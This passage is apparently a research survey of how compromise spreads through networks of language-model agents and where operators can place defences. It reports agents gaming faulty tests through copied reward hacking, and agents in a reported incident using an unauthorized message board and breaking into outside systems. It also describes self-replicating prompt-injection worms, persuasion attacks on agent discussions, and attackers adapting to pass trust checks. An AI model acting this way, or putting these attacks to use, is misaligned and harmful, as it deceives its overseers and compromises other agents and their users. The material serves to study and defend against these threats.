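When agents discuss a question and revise their answers, a compromised agent's position matters a great deal. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe such discussions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for human groups. Let $b_i(t)$ be agent $i$'s opinion after round $t$, for example the probability it gives to an answer, and let $s_i$ be its opinion before the discussion. In each round, the agent mixes its original opinion, its current one and those of its neighbours:

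$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma_i s_i+(1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t)+(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Big].$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the agent's attachment to its original opinion, $\alpha_i$ is its reluctance to change its current one, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to neighbour $j$. The weights add up to 1.

The attacker is an agent with $\gamma=1$, which never changes its opinion. If the others have no attachment to their original opinions, one such attacker eventually wins over everyone it is connected to, from any position. If they have some, the result depends on $\psi$, the weight of the neighbours' opinions in an agent's final opinion:

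$$\psi=\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}.$$

In a group of $N$ agents, an attacker at the hub of a star accounts for $(1+(N-1)\psi)/N$ of the group's average final opinion. With six agents, equal weights and $\psi=0.6$, that share is 67%, compared with 36% for an attacker in a complete network and 26% for one at a leaf of the star. Abedini and colleagues proved that the attacker's share is always largest at the hub, smaller in a complete network and smallest at a leaf.

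They then had groups of six agents, one of them an attacker, discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. They used six families of models and looked only at questions that the other agents would all have got right without the attacker. Attack success is the share of those agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. It averaged 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in a complete network and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf. (The resemblance to the example is partly a coincidence, because the formulas also count the attacker's own opinion.)

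The fitted equation explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the opinions the agents reported. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it only to data through the seventh round, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds.

Larger groups were generally harder to mislead, but size protected them less when the attacker controlled the hub. That attacker has the advantage that the defender had in Goyal and Vigier's protected star.

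### Two reproduction numbers for one worm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that copies itself from agent to agent. The trials used isolated copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. A trial succeeded only if the infection survived a restart, carried out its task and then passed itself on during routine use. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% for the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

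They also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. The chains averaged more than four hops when the infection travelled in an unchanging file, but only three when each agent had to write the text out again, because the copies became vaguer.

To project these measurements onto a population of 40,000 agents, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle. For Minimax-M2.5, this gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle at the start of an outbreak. They call this figure a reproduction number, but that term usually means the total number of infections an agent causes while it remains infected.

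They also calculate a figure closer to the usual one, which depends on how long infections last. They assumed that operators clean up 5% of infections per cycle, so an infection lasts about 20 cycles. With $p$ as the success rate in the trials and $c$ as the share of infections cleaned up per cycle, their formula is

$$R=\frac{\ln(1+5p)}{-\ln(1-c)}.$$

The logarithms convert growth and clean-up per cycle into continuous rates. The result is between 21 and 32, depending on the model.

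| Model | Measured success | New infections per cycle | $R$ with 5% cleaned up | $R$ with 50% cleaned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.84 | 4.2 | 32 | 2.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 21 | 1.6 |

Only the success rates in this table come from experiments. In the projection, an outbreak among Minimax agents nearly reaches its maximum within seven or eight cycles. Depending on the model, 95% to 97% of agents are infected in the long run if operators clean up 5% per cycle, and 37% to 58% if they clean up half.

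The projection also assumes that each agent meets new contacts in every cycle. An agent that always deals with the same five others cannot infect more than five until somebody cleans one of them, so values of 21 or 32 would be impossible. Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to be slower than their tests suggest, because channels are busier, people may notice odd requests and some operators change the default settings.

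One simplification has the opposite effect. Some Kimi agents blocked the infection's task but still passed the infection on. They did so in 55% of trials, although only 40% of trials met all three conditions for success.

### Outbreaks counted case by case

*AgentWorm* multiplies a measured rate by an assumed number of contacts, whereas *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) counts who infected whom in complete simulated outbreaks. Its agents are personal assistants that have private memories and cannot contact each other, but their users exchange documents. An assistant that reads an infected document may store the attacker's goal in its memory and later write it into a new document, which another user's assistant then reads.

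The largest simulations had 30 assistants, three infected documents at the start and up to 60 time steps. The researchers built three such networks and ran each with four models. In the next table, the chance of infection per reading comes from smaller networks, and the other figures from the large ones.

| Model | Chance of infection per reading | $R$, infected by step 15 | $R$, infected in steps 16–30 | Share of assistants reached |
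|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.69 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.76 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.94 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.00 | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% |

The reproduction number fell below 1 as the outbreaks ran out of uninfected assistants. It had to fall eventually, because each assistant catches the infection from at most one other, so the average over a whole outbreak is always below 1. Only the early figures show how fast an outbreak can grow, and each is based on only 19 to 30 assistants. A single assistant that infected 19 others raised the figure for Kimi-K2.6 from about 1.4 to 2.12.

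Such superspreading was common. Of the 318 infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. GPT-5.6 Luna was the exception, as no assistant infected more than three others. Sometimes a single document was the superspreader, such as one that an assistant wrote at step 5, which directly infected 14 other assistants over the next 41 steps.

An assistant's position had little effect on whether it caught the infection. Among assistants with at least five tasks, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others caught it. However, well-connected assistants were usually exposed earlier, and each of the three largest spreaders was the most widely read assistant in its run.

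In 10 of the 12 outbreaks, a single one of the three seed documents accounted for more than half of the infected assistants. This is consistent with the diminishing returns from extra seeds in the basic cascade models, although the experiment did not vary the number of seeds.

In these simulations, outside help restored weakened copies of the attack at each hand-off. In tests without that help, on a different model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash), one document passed the complete infection to only 21% of assistants in the smaller networks.

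### Several kinds of agent

A single reproduction number can mislead when agents have different roles. Wu and colleagues use a next-generation matrix, a standard tool in epidemiology. Its entry $K_{ba}$ is the average number of agents of type $b$ that one infected agent of type $a$ goes on to infect:

$$K_{ba}=\frac{\lambda_{a\to b}}{\gamma_a}\,q_{a\to b}.$$

Here $\lambda_{a\to b}$ is the rate at which an infected agent of type $a$ passes text to agents of type $b$, and $q_{a\to b}$ is the average chance that a recipient adopts the harmful behaviour. Infected agents of type $a$ recover or are isolated at rate $\gamma_a$, so an infection lasts $1/\gamma_a$ on average. This $\gamma_a$ is not the attachment to an opinion in the model above.

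The reproduction number of the whole system is the spectral radius of $K$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If this number is below 1, outbreaks die out. Their expected size, including the seeds, is then the sum of the entries of $(I-K)^{-1}v$, where $v$ lists the number of seeds of each type. If the reproduction number is above 1, a large outbreak is possible but not certain.

Suppose a company runs orchestrators, which hand out tasks, and workers, which carry them out. An infected orchestrator infects 3 workers and 0.2 other orchestrators on average. An infected worker infects 0.1 orchestrators and 0.2 other workers. The matrix of these averages has a spectral radius of about 0.75, which is below 1, so outbreaks die out even though each infected orchestrator infects more than three agents. An outbreak reaches about 11 agents on average if it starts with an orchestrator and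 fewer than 3 if it starts with a worker. If each infected worker infected more than about 0.21 orchestrators, the spectral radius would exceed 1 and outbreaks could keep growing.

Wu and colleagues did not estimate this matrix for a real system because they had no data on contact or recovery rates. They measured how often an agent carries out a harmful action after taking over another agent's unfinished harmful work. Across 20 test scenarios, the four model configurations in their main comparison carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% when given ordinary tasks. Each configuration ran each scenario once, so 5% is a single case.

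Even a low rate of spontaneous failure can produce a first case in a large population. If each decision independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 30,000 decisions is about 95%.

### Cheating without an attacker

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that harmful behaviour can spread without an outsider's involvement. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. An agent could honestly fail that test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the test with a trick the instructions forbade.

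Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, in which each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 were always honest. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings.

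Agents with cheating neighbours may differ from other agents in other ways, such as the problem they were solving, so the difference between 44% and 2% does not prove contagion by itself. Vaid's controlled experiments are stronger evidence because they changed only what an agent saw. The next table shows the share of agents that cheated after seeing zero, one or three cheats that the system had accepted. The last column shows what the share would be if each cheat had the same independent chance of leading an agent to cheat.

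| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats | Three cheats, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that how models rank may depend on the setting, because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model.

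In a swarm of 100 Google DeepMind agents working together on 71 open problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker, and the trick spread through a shared library and later through direct messages, according to DeepMind's account as quoted in Import AI (2026). According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 9% of the agents exploited the flaw outright and another 5% were converts. Other agents challenged the cheating, so it did not spread to every agent, even though all of them could read the library.

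### Independent cascades, thresholds and neither

Researchers call contagion simple when one active neighbour can be enough to activate an agent, as in the independent cascade model, and complex when an agent may need reinforcement from several, as in a threshold model.

The document outbreaks look mostly like simple contagion. Of the infected assistants that did not hold the starting documents, 90% had read no known infected document before the one that infected them. Vaid's table also suggests simple contagion, because the first cheat had by far the largest effect.

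The shape of the network gives weaker evidence. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) explains that long-range links speed up simple contagion but can be useless when agents need reinforcement, because each link delivers only one exposure. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34% of agents when links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other. The difference favours simple contagion, but the experiment had little power to detect it.

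However, repeated exposures aren't independent. Three cheats persuaded fewer GPT-4.1 and Terra agents than independence predicts, and repeated attempts by the worm also succeeded less often than it predicts. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the worm's success rate was 54% on the first attempt and 78% after up to three, whereas three independent attempts would have given 90%. Some combinations of agent and task seem to resist every attempt, so the average success rate across all combinations overstates the value of trying again.

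The basic model also gives each newly active node only one chance to activate each neighbour, but an infected document can keep exposing new readers for dozens of steps and can reinfect an assistant after somebody has wiped its memory. A better model would treat documents as nodes too.

Influence in discussions between agents is closer to a threshold model. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which agents responded weakly to a few disagreeing neighbours and much more strongly once enough neighbours disagreed.

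Abedini and colleagues' equation is closely related to Kempe and colleagues' linear threshold model, in which a node's chance of becoming active equals the total weight of its active neighbours. If we multiply each weight $w_{ij}$ by $\psi$, a seed at the hub of a star gives exactly the same result in both models. With the numbers used above, a seed at a leaf reaches an average of 23% of the group in the threshold model and 26% in the opinion model. The results differ because the hub and the leaves repeatedly influence each other's opinions. Opinions can also return to their starting values, while an active node in the threshold model stays active.

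Some of Vaid's results fit neither model. In both models, inactive neighbours have no influence, but 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest colleagues fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. The same cheat also spread more readily when the system had labelled it as accepted than when the system had rejected it, so the chance of transmission depends on the message's content as well as the edge.

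Infections also vary in how long they last. The worm survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Cheating depended more on the conversation. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### One model, one weakness

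In their basic form, both cascade models draw the chance events for each edge or node independently. But copies of the same language model share their weights and often their instructions, so an attack that works on one copy is likely to work on the others.

Suppose an infection must pass along a chain of ten agents, each running a copy of the same model, and that an agent catches it half the time in tests with many different attacks. If each agent's response is independent, the infection reaches the end of the chain with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. But if half of the attacks work on every copy and the other half on none, that probability is 50%. The average chance of infection per contact is the same in both cases, so a reproduction number calculated from it doesn't reveal that a single attack could infect every agent.

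Vaid's networks came close to this all-or-nothing pattern. Cheating spread widely on one problem, while on another all 3,055 agents followed the rule, counting each agent once per round. Shared instructions can also make many agents fail at once without contagion. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do so. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

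In real incidents, it is hard to tell whether compromise spread between agents or arose in each one separately. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators spent six days reconstructing the growth of a swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into outside computer systems. Wu and colleagues cite findings that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and some 700 took part in the attack. The agents may have found the board through a hidden channel, but Wu and colleagues note that they could also have received the same inputs or discovered it independently. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour triggered by context may be correlated across copies of a model.

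Shared weaknesses also make attacks less work, since an attacker has to find each one only once. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 109 test runs to find an attack that spread reliably among copies of GPT-OSS-120B, and 4,002 to find one for GPT-5.6 Luna. It then used each attack unchanged in networks that were not used in the search.

A population of different models might be harder to infect, but neither these simulations nor Vaid's networks tested this, because every agent in a given run used the same model. Wu and colleagues' matrix could describe a mixed population if somebody measured how often each model infects each of the others. Even then, the matrix would contain only averages, so the reproduction number would not reveal a weakness that several models share.

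## Where to place defences in a network of AI agents

The operator of a group of language-model agents can rarely check every message between them, because each check takes time and money, and some checks block harmless messages. The operator therefore has the usual defender's problem of deciding where to place a few protections against an attacker who chooses where to start.

### Moves, information and losses

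*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by the boundary they protect. An agent has boundaries with its users, its tools and other agents, and there is a boundary between its decisions and its actions. The system as a whole also has a boundary with the outside world. At these boundaries, the operator can install guards (programs that check messages and block suspicious ones), make agents sign their messages, limit each agent's tools, isolate some agents or remove links. The attacker chooses an entry point, such as a user request, a document, a tool's output or an agent it already controls.

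An attacker who can send requests may soon notice a missing tool or link. Guards are easier to hide, and the operator can move them between tasks, so randomizing the placement of defences is mainly useful for guards.

Studies differ on how much the attacker knows about the network. In the experiments of Abedini and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know the network's connections. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) considers an attacker who works out the connections by sending queries, and a defence that shows the attacker a false network. A cautious defender assumes that the attacker knows the network.

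Let $q_D$ be the probability that the operator chooses the set of defences $D$, and let $h(A\mid D)$ be the expected harm if the attacker starts from the entry points $A$. Defences also make the system less useful, and $c(D)$ is the value of the ordinary work they block or spoil. The operator solves

$$\min_{q}\ \max_{|A|\le k_A}\ \sum_D q_D\,\big[h(A\mid D)+c(D)\big].$$

The harm can be measured by counting compromised agents, perhaps with more weight on those that control dangerous tools. The attacker cannot influence the lost work, $c(D)$, so its best response is the same whether or not it cares about that loss. The first section's result for zero-sum games therefore still holds, and the operator loses nothing if the attacker learns the odds.

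### One guard for six agents

In groups of six agents, Abedini and colleagues found that an attacker at the hub of a star network misled 65% of the other agents, and one at a leaf misled 24%. Suppose these rates apply and the operator has one guard, which stops the attack completely if it watches the agent the attacker controls and otherwise does nothing. The table gives the expected share of agents misled.

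| Guard's position | Attacker at the hub | Attacker at a leaf | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Any agent, with equal probability | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Always the hub | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Hub 66% of the time, otherwise a random leaf | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

To find the best plan, let $x$ be the probability of guarding the hub. Each leaf then has a guard with probability $(1-x)/5$. The attacker is indifferent between the two positions when

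$$0.65\,(1-x)=0.24\Big(1-\frac{1-x}{5}\Big),$$

which gives $x\approx 0.66$. Most of the benefit comes from recognizing that the hub matters. Randomizing reduces the loss only from 0.24 to 0.22, and only if the guard is reliable. If it catches fewer than about 63% of attacks, the hub remains the attacker's best target even with a permanent guard, so the guard should never leave it.

Only the two success rates come from experiments, and they are averages over several models. The perfect guard is an assumption, as is the attacker's ability to take over any agent equally easily. If the attacker can reach only the leaves, guarding the hub is useless under these rules, but guarding a random leaf reduces the loss to 0.19.

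The answer also depends on what the guard inspects. In a star, everything a leaf sends to the others passes through the hub, so a guard that also checks the hub's incoming messages could stop attacks that start at either the hub or a leaf. *BlindGuard* (2025), a system for detecting malicious agents, shows the risks of relying on the centre. If the detector misses a compromised leaf, the hub can pass that leaf's message to everyone. In one test the detector also flagged an innocent hub, and isolating it would have cut off all the other agents.

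With one guard, the star is safer than a complete network. In the complete network, an attacker misled 33% of the other agents from any position, and the best plan, guarding a random agent, leaves a loss of 0.28. Without a guard, the complete network is safer, with a loss of 0.33 against 0.65 for the star. The advantage of Goyal and Vigier's protected star therefore carries over to this example.

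Whether the guard is worth having depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose false alarms spoil 5% of ordinary tasks, and the operator considers a spoiled task as bad as an attack that misleads every agent. The best plan reduces the loss from an attack by 0.43, so the guard does more good than harm only if at least 12% of tasks are under attack. An operator who expects fewer attacks needs a guard with fewer false alarms.

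### How many agents need guards

For a large population, epidemiology gives a rough estimate. Suppose an infected agent would infect $R$ others if nobody had a guard, and the operator guards a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of agents. If a guard stops a fraction $e$ of attacks on its agent, each infected agent infects $R(1-ef)$ others on average. The outbreak dies out if this number is below 1, which requires

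$$f>\frac{1}{e}\Big(1-\frac{1}{R}\Big).$$

If guards block every attack, the operator must guard a fraction $1-1/R$ of agents to keep an infection from growing, where $R$ is the number of new infections per infected agent per cycle. This is the standard immunization threshold. For the worm with $R = 4.2$, it is 76% of all agents. If guards miss one attack in ten, the operator must guard 85%, and if guards miss more than 24% of attacks, even guarding every agent is not enough.

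The 76% figure assumes that an infection lasts only one cycle. In the projection by Zhang and colleagues, operators clean up 5% of infections per cycle, so each infected agent has many chances to spread the worm. Under their formula, almost 99% of agents then need perfect guards. If operators clean up half of the infections per cycle, the requirement falls to 76%.

The calculation also assumes random mixing, where every agent is equally likely to meet every other. In the simulated outbreaks of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a few assistants did most of the spreading, and 43% of those infected by step 30 infected nobody, even though they had about 20 or more steps left. Many randomly placed guards would therefore watch assistants that would never infect anyone. An operator cannot identify the worst spreaders in advance, but the assistants whose documents have the most readers are a reasonable guess.

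Besides adding guards, defenders can lower $R$ by limiting how many agents each agent can reach. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) models an outbreak in which each compromised agent reaches $k$ others and infects each with probability $p$. Only the product $kp$ matters for the threshold, so making a model ten times harder to infect does not help if each message reaches ten times as many agents. On a forum where every agent reads every post, $k$ is the number of agents minus one, so an outbreak passes the threshold in a population of more than ten even with the most resistant model in that study.

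*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) splits the number of new infections into five factors and names a defence for each.

| Factor | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| How often agents make contact | Isolating agents from each other's messages |
| Chance that the harmful content is delivered | Quarantining messages and files |
| Chance that it works on the recipient | Strict parsing, and data that cannot run as code |
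| Chance that it persists | A start-up state that nothing can change |
| How long the infected agent stays active | Detecting it and revoking its credentials |

Because the factors multiply, several moderate improvements can replace one nearly perfect defence. Reducing any three of them by 40% each would lower 4.2 to about 0.9. According to the same study, real systems violate the assumptions behind such thresholds, for example when agents share a backend or defenders adapt.

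### Treating the infected as well as the attackers

Detectors often look only for the agents the attacker originally controlled, which may not be enough. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) stopped the attackers after one round of discussion but left the infected agents alone, and those agents kept spreading the false content. After three rounds, attack success was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for malicious tools than when they treated both groups.

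Their system, published in January 2026, uses a neural network to track how each agent's messages change from round to round and to classify the agent as an attacker, infected or harmless. An infected agent must have caught the infection from a neighbour, so if one appears to be surrounded by harmless agents, the system rechecks either that agent's classification or its neighbours'. It then replaces suspected attackers with copies of a harmless agent and has a language model clean up the messages of infected ones, which leaves every link in place so the group can continue working.

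The next table shows the percentage of agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds, in randomly connected groups running GPT-4o-mini. G-Safeguard is an earlier system that looks only for the original attackers.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions, on common-sense questions | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |
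| Malicious tools | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |

With protection, the models processed less than 10% more tokens (units of text). The benefit was smaller in larger groups. With 50 agents, INFA-Guard reduced the share from 17.3% to 9.2%, although Zhou and colleagues had not retrained it for groups of that size. INFA-Guard must observe at least one round before it can act, and its training requires examples with known attackers. The attacks came from published datasets, so these results don't show how well it would work against attacks designed to evade it.

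### What a signature proves

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defences in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They ran 14 types of attack, with 50 variants each, on three models and reported the highest success rate for each type.

| Defence | Attack type | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% |
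| Checking everything that enters or leaves an agent | Tool outputs | 43% | 9.5% |
| Monitoring for unusual communication | Manipulating the orchestrator | 28% | 4.5% |

The fourth defence limited each agent to the tools its role required and enforced this limit outside the language model. It stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool, because even an agent under the attacker's control had no access to such tools.

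Paul and Nandy report that all four defences together reduced the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%, although their rates by category average 3.2% when weighted in the same way. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds. The component that checks content for hidden instructions wrongly flagged 2.3% of messages.

The 2.8% attack success rate with signed messages calls for some caution. Paul and Nandy explain that signing blocks three of the four attacks between agents because an attacker cannot forge a signature by injecting instructions. The fourth attack uses very long messages to push the recipient's original instructions out of its working memory, and it succeeded 28% of the time without signing. If signing doesn't affect this attack, the average success rate across all four should be at least 7%.

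A signature also shows only who sent a message. If a worm causes an agent to forward it, the agent signs the message with its own valid key. Signing should therefore work well against outsiders who impersonate an agent, but much less well against the infections in the previous section. The record of origin is more useful against those infections because it can help the operator trace them to their source.

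This test used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which were all old by late 2026, and attacks that were fixed in advance. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who adapted to a defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

### Choosing which channels to watch

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to the full game. It ranks the channels between agents by how much damage false information would do if it entered there. Six of the eight measures in its score describe the channel's place in the network, for example by counting how many of the shortest routes use it. The other two measure how much accuracy on ordinary tasks drops if the operator removes the channel or replaces its messages with filler. The operator can compute the score without examples of attacks.

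The main test used a customer-service system in which agents with different information decided on refunds and repairs. Guards compared each message with the other evidence its recipient had.

| Channels with guards | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| Top-ranked 20% | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Well-placed guards on a fifth of the channels worked almost as well as guards on every channel, but even full coverage missed two thirds of the attacks. Once the first 20% of channels are guarded, a better detector would help more than additional guards. In the worm example, putting a detector this weak on every agent would reduce new infections per cycle only from 4.2 to about 2.8.

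Placement mattered less when agents could check each other's claims. Corrupting a single channel in the customer-service system succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents formed a chain, but only 10% when all of them were connected. When identical agents debated a question they had all seen, attacks succeeded about 7% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues then gave the attacker three entry channels and the defender two perfect guards. The attacker knew the ranking, and in the harder version also knew the defender's rule for placing guards. The next table gives the attacker's success rate on three sparse networks.

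| Placement of the two guards | Knows the ranking | Also knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two channels | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Two chosen at random from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Two chosen at random from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |

Of the few simple rules Li and colleagues compared, choosing at random from the top four has the lowest worst case, for the same reason that randomizing helps in the two-star game. They did not compute the best mixed strategy, so a better defence or a more damaging attack may exist.

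Solving the game exactly looks feasible for networks of this size. The study's star network has eight channels, so there are 28 ways to place two guards and 56 ways to choose three entry points. Measuring all 1,568 combinations on the study's 20 customer-service tasks would take about 31,000 runs, compared with about 240,000 in the whole study. Larger networks would need a double oracle algorithm, with payoffs from experiments or a fitted cascade model.

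As of early December 2026, no published work appears to solve a game in which a defender commits to a defence, an attacker then chooses seeds, and contagion spreads between language-model agents. Related games exist for other systems. In *Adversary-as-Agents* (2026), the operator of a wireless network commits to a layout and the attacker then distributes its budget. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Link Reconfiguration to Reduce Malicious Input Controllability* (2026), the defender moves second, changing links after seeing which node the attacker holds.

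### Security games for AI oversight

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed three ways to use Stackelberg security games to allocate scarce resources for AI safety. An organization that trains models could decide which human feedback to audit for sabotage. An evaluator could divide its reviewers between areas such as coding, medicine and law, weighing the frequency of failures against their severity. A company with several models could decide which one to trust with each task, assuming that attackers will look for the weakest assignment.

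The main argument for the proposal is that such games already work in practice. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that security games for air marshals, the Coast Guard and airport police have saved the US government over $100 million. Critics could reply that airports have a known list of targets, whereas AI systems can fail in ways nobody has listed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that nobody yet knows how to estimate the payoffs reliably or represent failures that arise only when models interact.

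The standard security game they describe leaves out contagion. The attacker chooses one target, and the payoff depends only on that target and whether it is protected. If an operator applied this game to the six-agent star and valued all agents equally, it would guard each with the same probability, and an attacker at the hub would mislead 54% of the others. The operator could correct this by setting each agent's value to the damage an attack starting there would cause. This correction gives the right answer when there is one seed and one guard that watches only its own agent.

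A security game that values each agent separately fails when the effect of one guard depends on the others. In the first section's example, with two routes to a target, protecting both routes half the time was better than always protecting exactly one, but such a game cannot distinguish the two plans. The methods for contagion games handle these combinations. Tambe, who co-wrote the proposal, helped develop them to model how government forces and insurgents compete for the support of local leaders. Nobody seems to have applied them to networks of AI agents yet.

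### When the network keeps changing

Many agent systems create channels as they work, so a defence plan based on an earlier version of the network may guard channels that no longer exist. Li and colleagues designed their ranking for workflows whose channels persist from one task to the next. For temporary channels, they suggest ranking reusable types of route or updating the scores while the system runs.

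Defenders can also set limits that don't depend on which agents are linked, such as tool permissions tied to an agent's role or a cap on how many others it can contact. If each contact spreads an infection with probability 0.84, keeping $R$ below 1 requires a cap of one contact before somebody cleans the infected agent, and few useful systems could work that way. If better training lowers the probability to 0.1, the cap can rise to nine.

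### When nobody knows the transmission rates

In the star, the best placement depends only on the ratio between the two success rates. If attacks are half as effective as expected from every position, the operator doesn't need to change the plan. But an error about the hub alone can lead to a large loss. If an attacker at the hub actually misled 90% of the others instead of the assumed 65%, guarding the hub 66% of the time would allow a loss of 0.31.

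The operator can plan for a range of rates instead. Guarding the hub 75% of the time keeps the loss below 0.23 for any hub rate up to 90%, if the rate for leaves is still 24%. This is only slightly worse than the best plan for the original rates, so extra protection for the hub adds little loss here and limits the damage if the hub rate is higher than expected.

### When the attacker studies the defence

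Abedini and colleagues tested a defence that assigns each agent a trust score. The operator first asks ten questions with known answers, and agents that do badly then have less influence on the others. They compared an ordinary attacker with one that answers the test questions correctly and starts lying afterwards. They also tried a version of the defence that keeps checking a random 20% of later questions. The table gives the share of agents misled.

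| Model | No trust scores | Initial test, ordinary attacker | Initial test, adaptive attacker | Test and later checks, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The initial test almost eliminated the ordinary attack on most models but gave the adaptive attacker a reputation to exploit. Random later checks helped a lot, but on three of the five models the adaptive attacker still did more damage than an attacker facing no trust scores. The adaptive attacker knew exactly when the test took place, which Abedini and colleagues consider a worst case.

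Ongoing, unpredictable checks are therefore better than a single check at entry, and the operator should test them against an attacker who knows the rules. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) similarly concludes that a defender who sets the strictness of security controls can suffer much greater losses by planning for an attacker who follows a simple rule when the real one changes its route after a failure.

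### When one attack works on every copy

The immunization threshold assumes that a guard's mistakes are independent. Suppose guards catch 90% of attacks, but all run the same model and miss the same 10%. An attacker who finds one of those attacks can use it everywhere, and the outbreak spreads as if there were no guards, whether the operator has protected 85% of agents or all of them. INFA-Guard replaces attackers with copies of a harmless agent, which could have a similar weakness because any attack that works on the original also works on the copies.

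Guards that run different models may help, but only if they miss different attacks. If each of two guards misses 10% of attacks, an attack gets past both 1% of the time when their mistakes are independent and up to 10% of the time when they have the same weaknesses. The operator can measure how much their misses overlap by testing both guards on the same attacks.

Defences that don't rely on a model's judgement are more dependable. Tool limits enforced outside the model and isolation between groups of agents both still hold after every agent has been fooled. If an operator divides 1,000 agents into 20 equal groups that cannot exchange messages or files, an attack with a single seed reaches at most 50 agents, even if it works on every agent. Isolation also prevents the groups from doing useful work together, so the operator has to decide how much of that work to give up before knowing whether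 such an attack exists.
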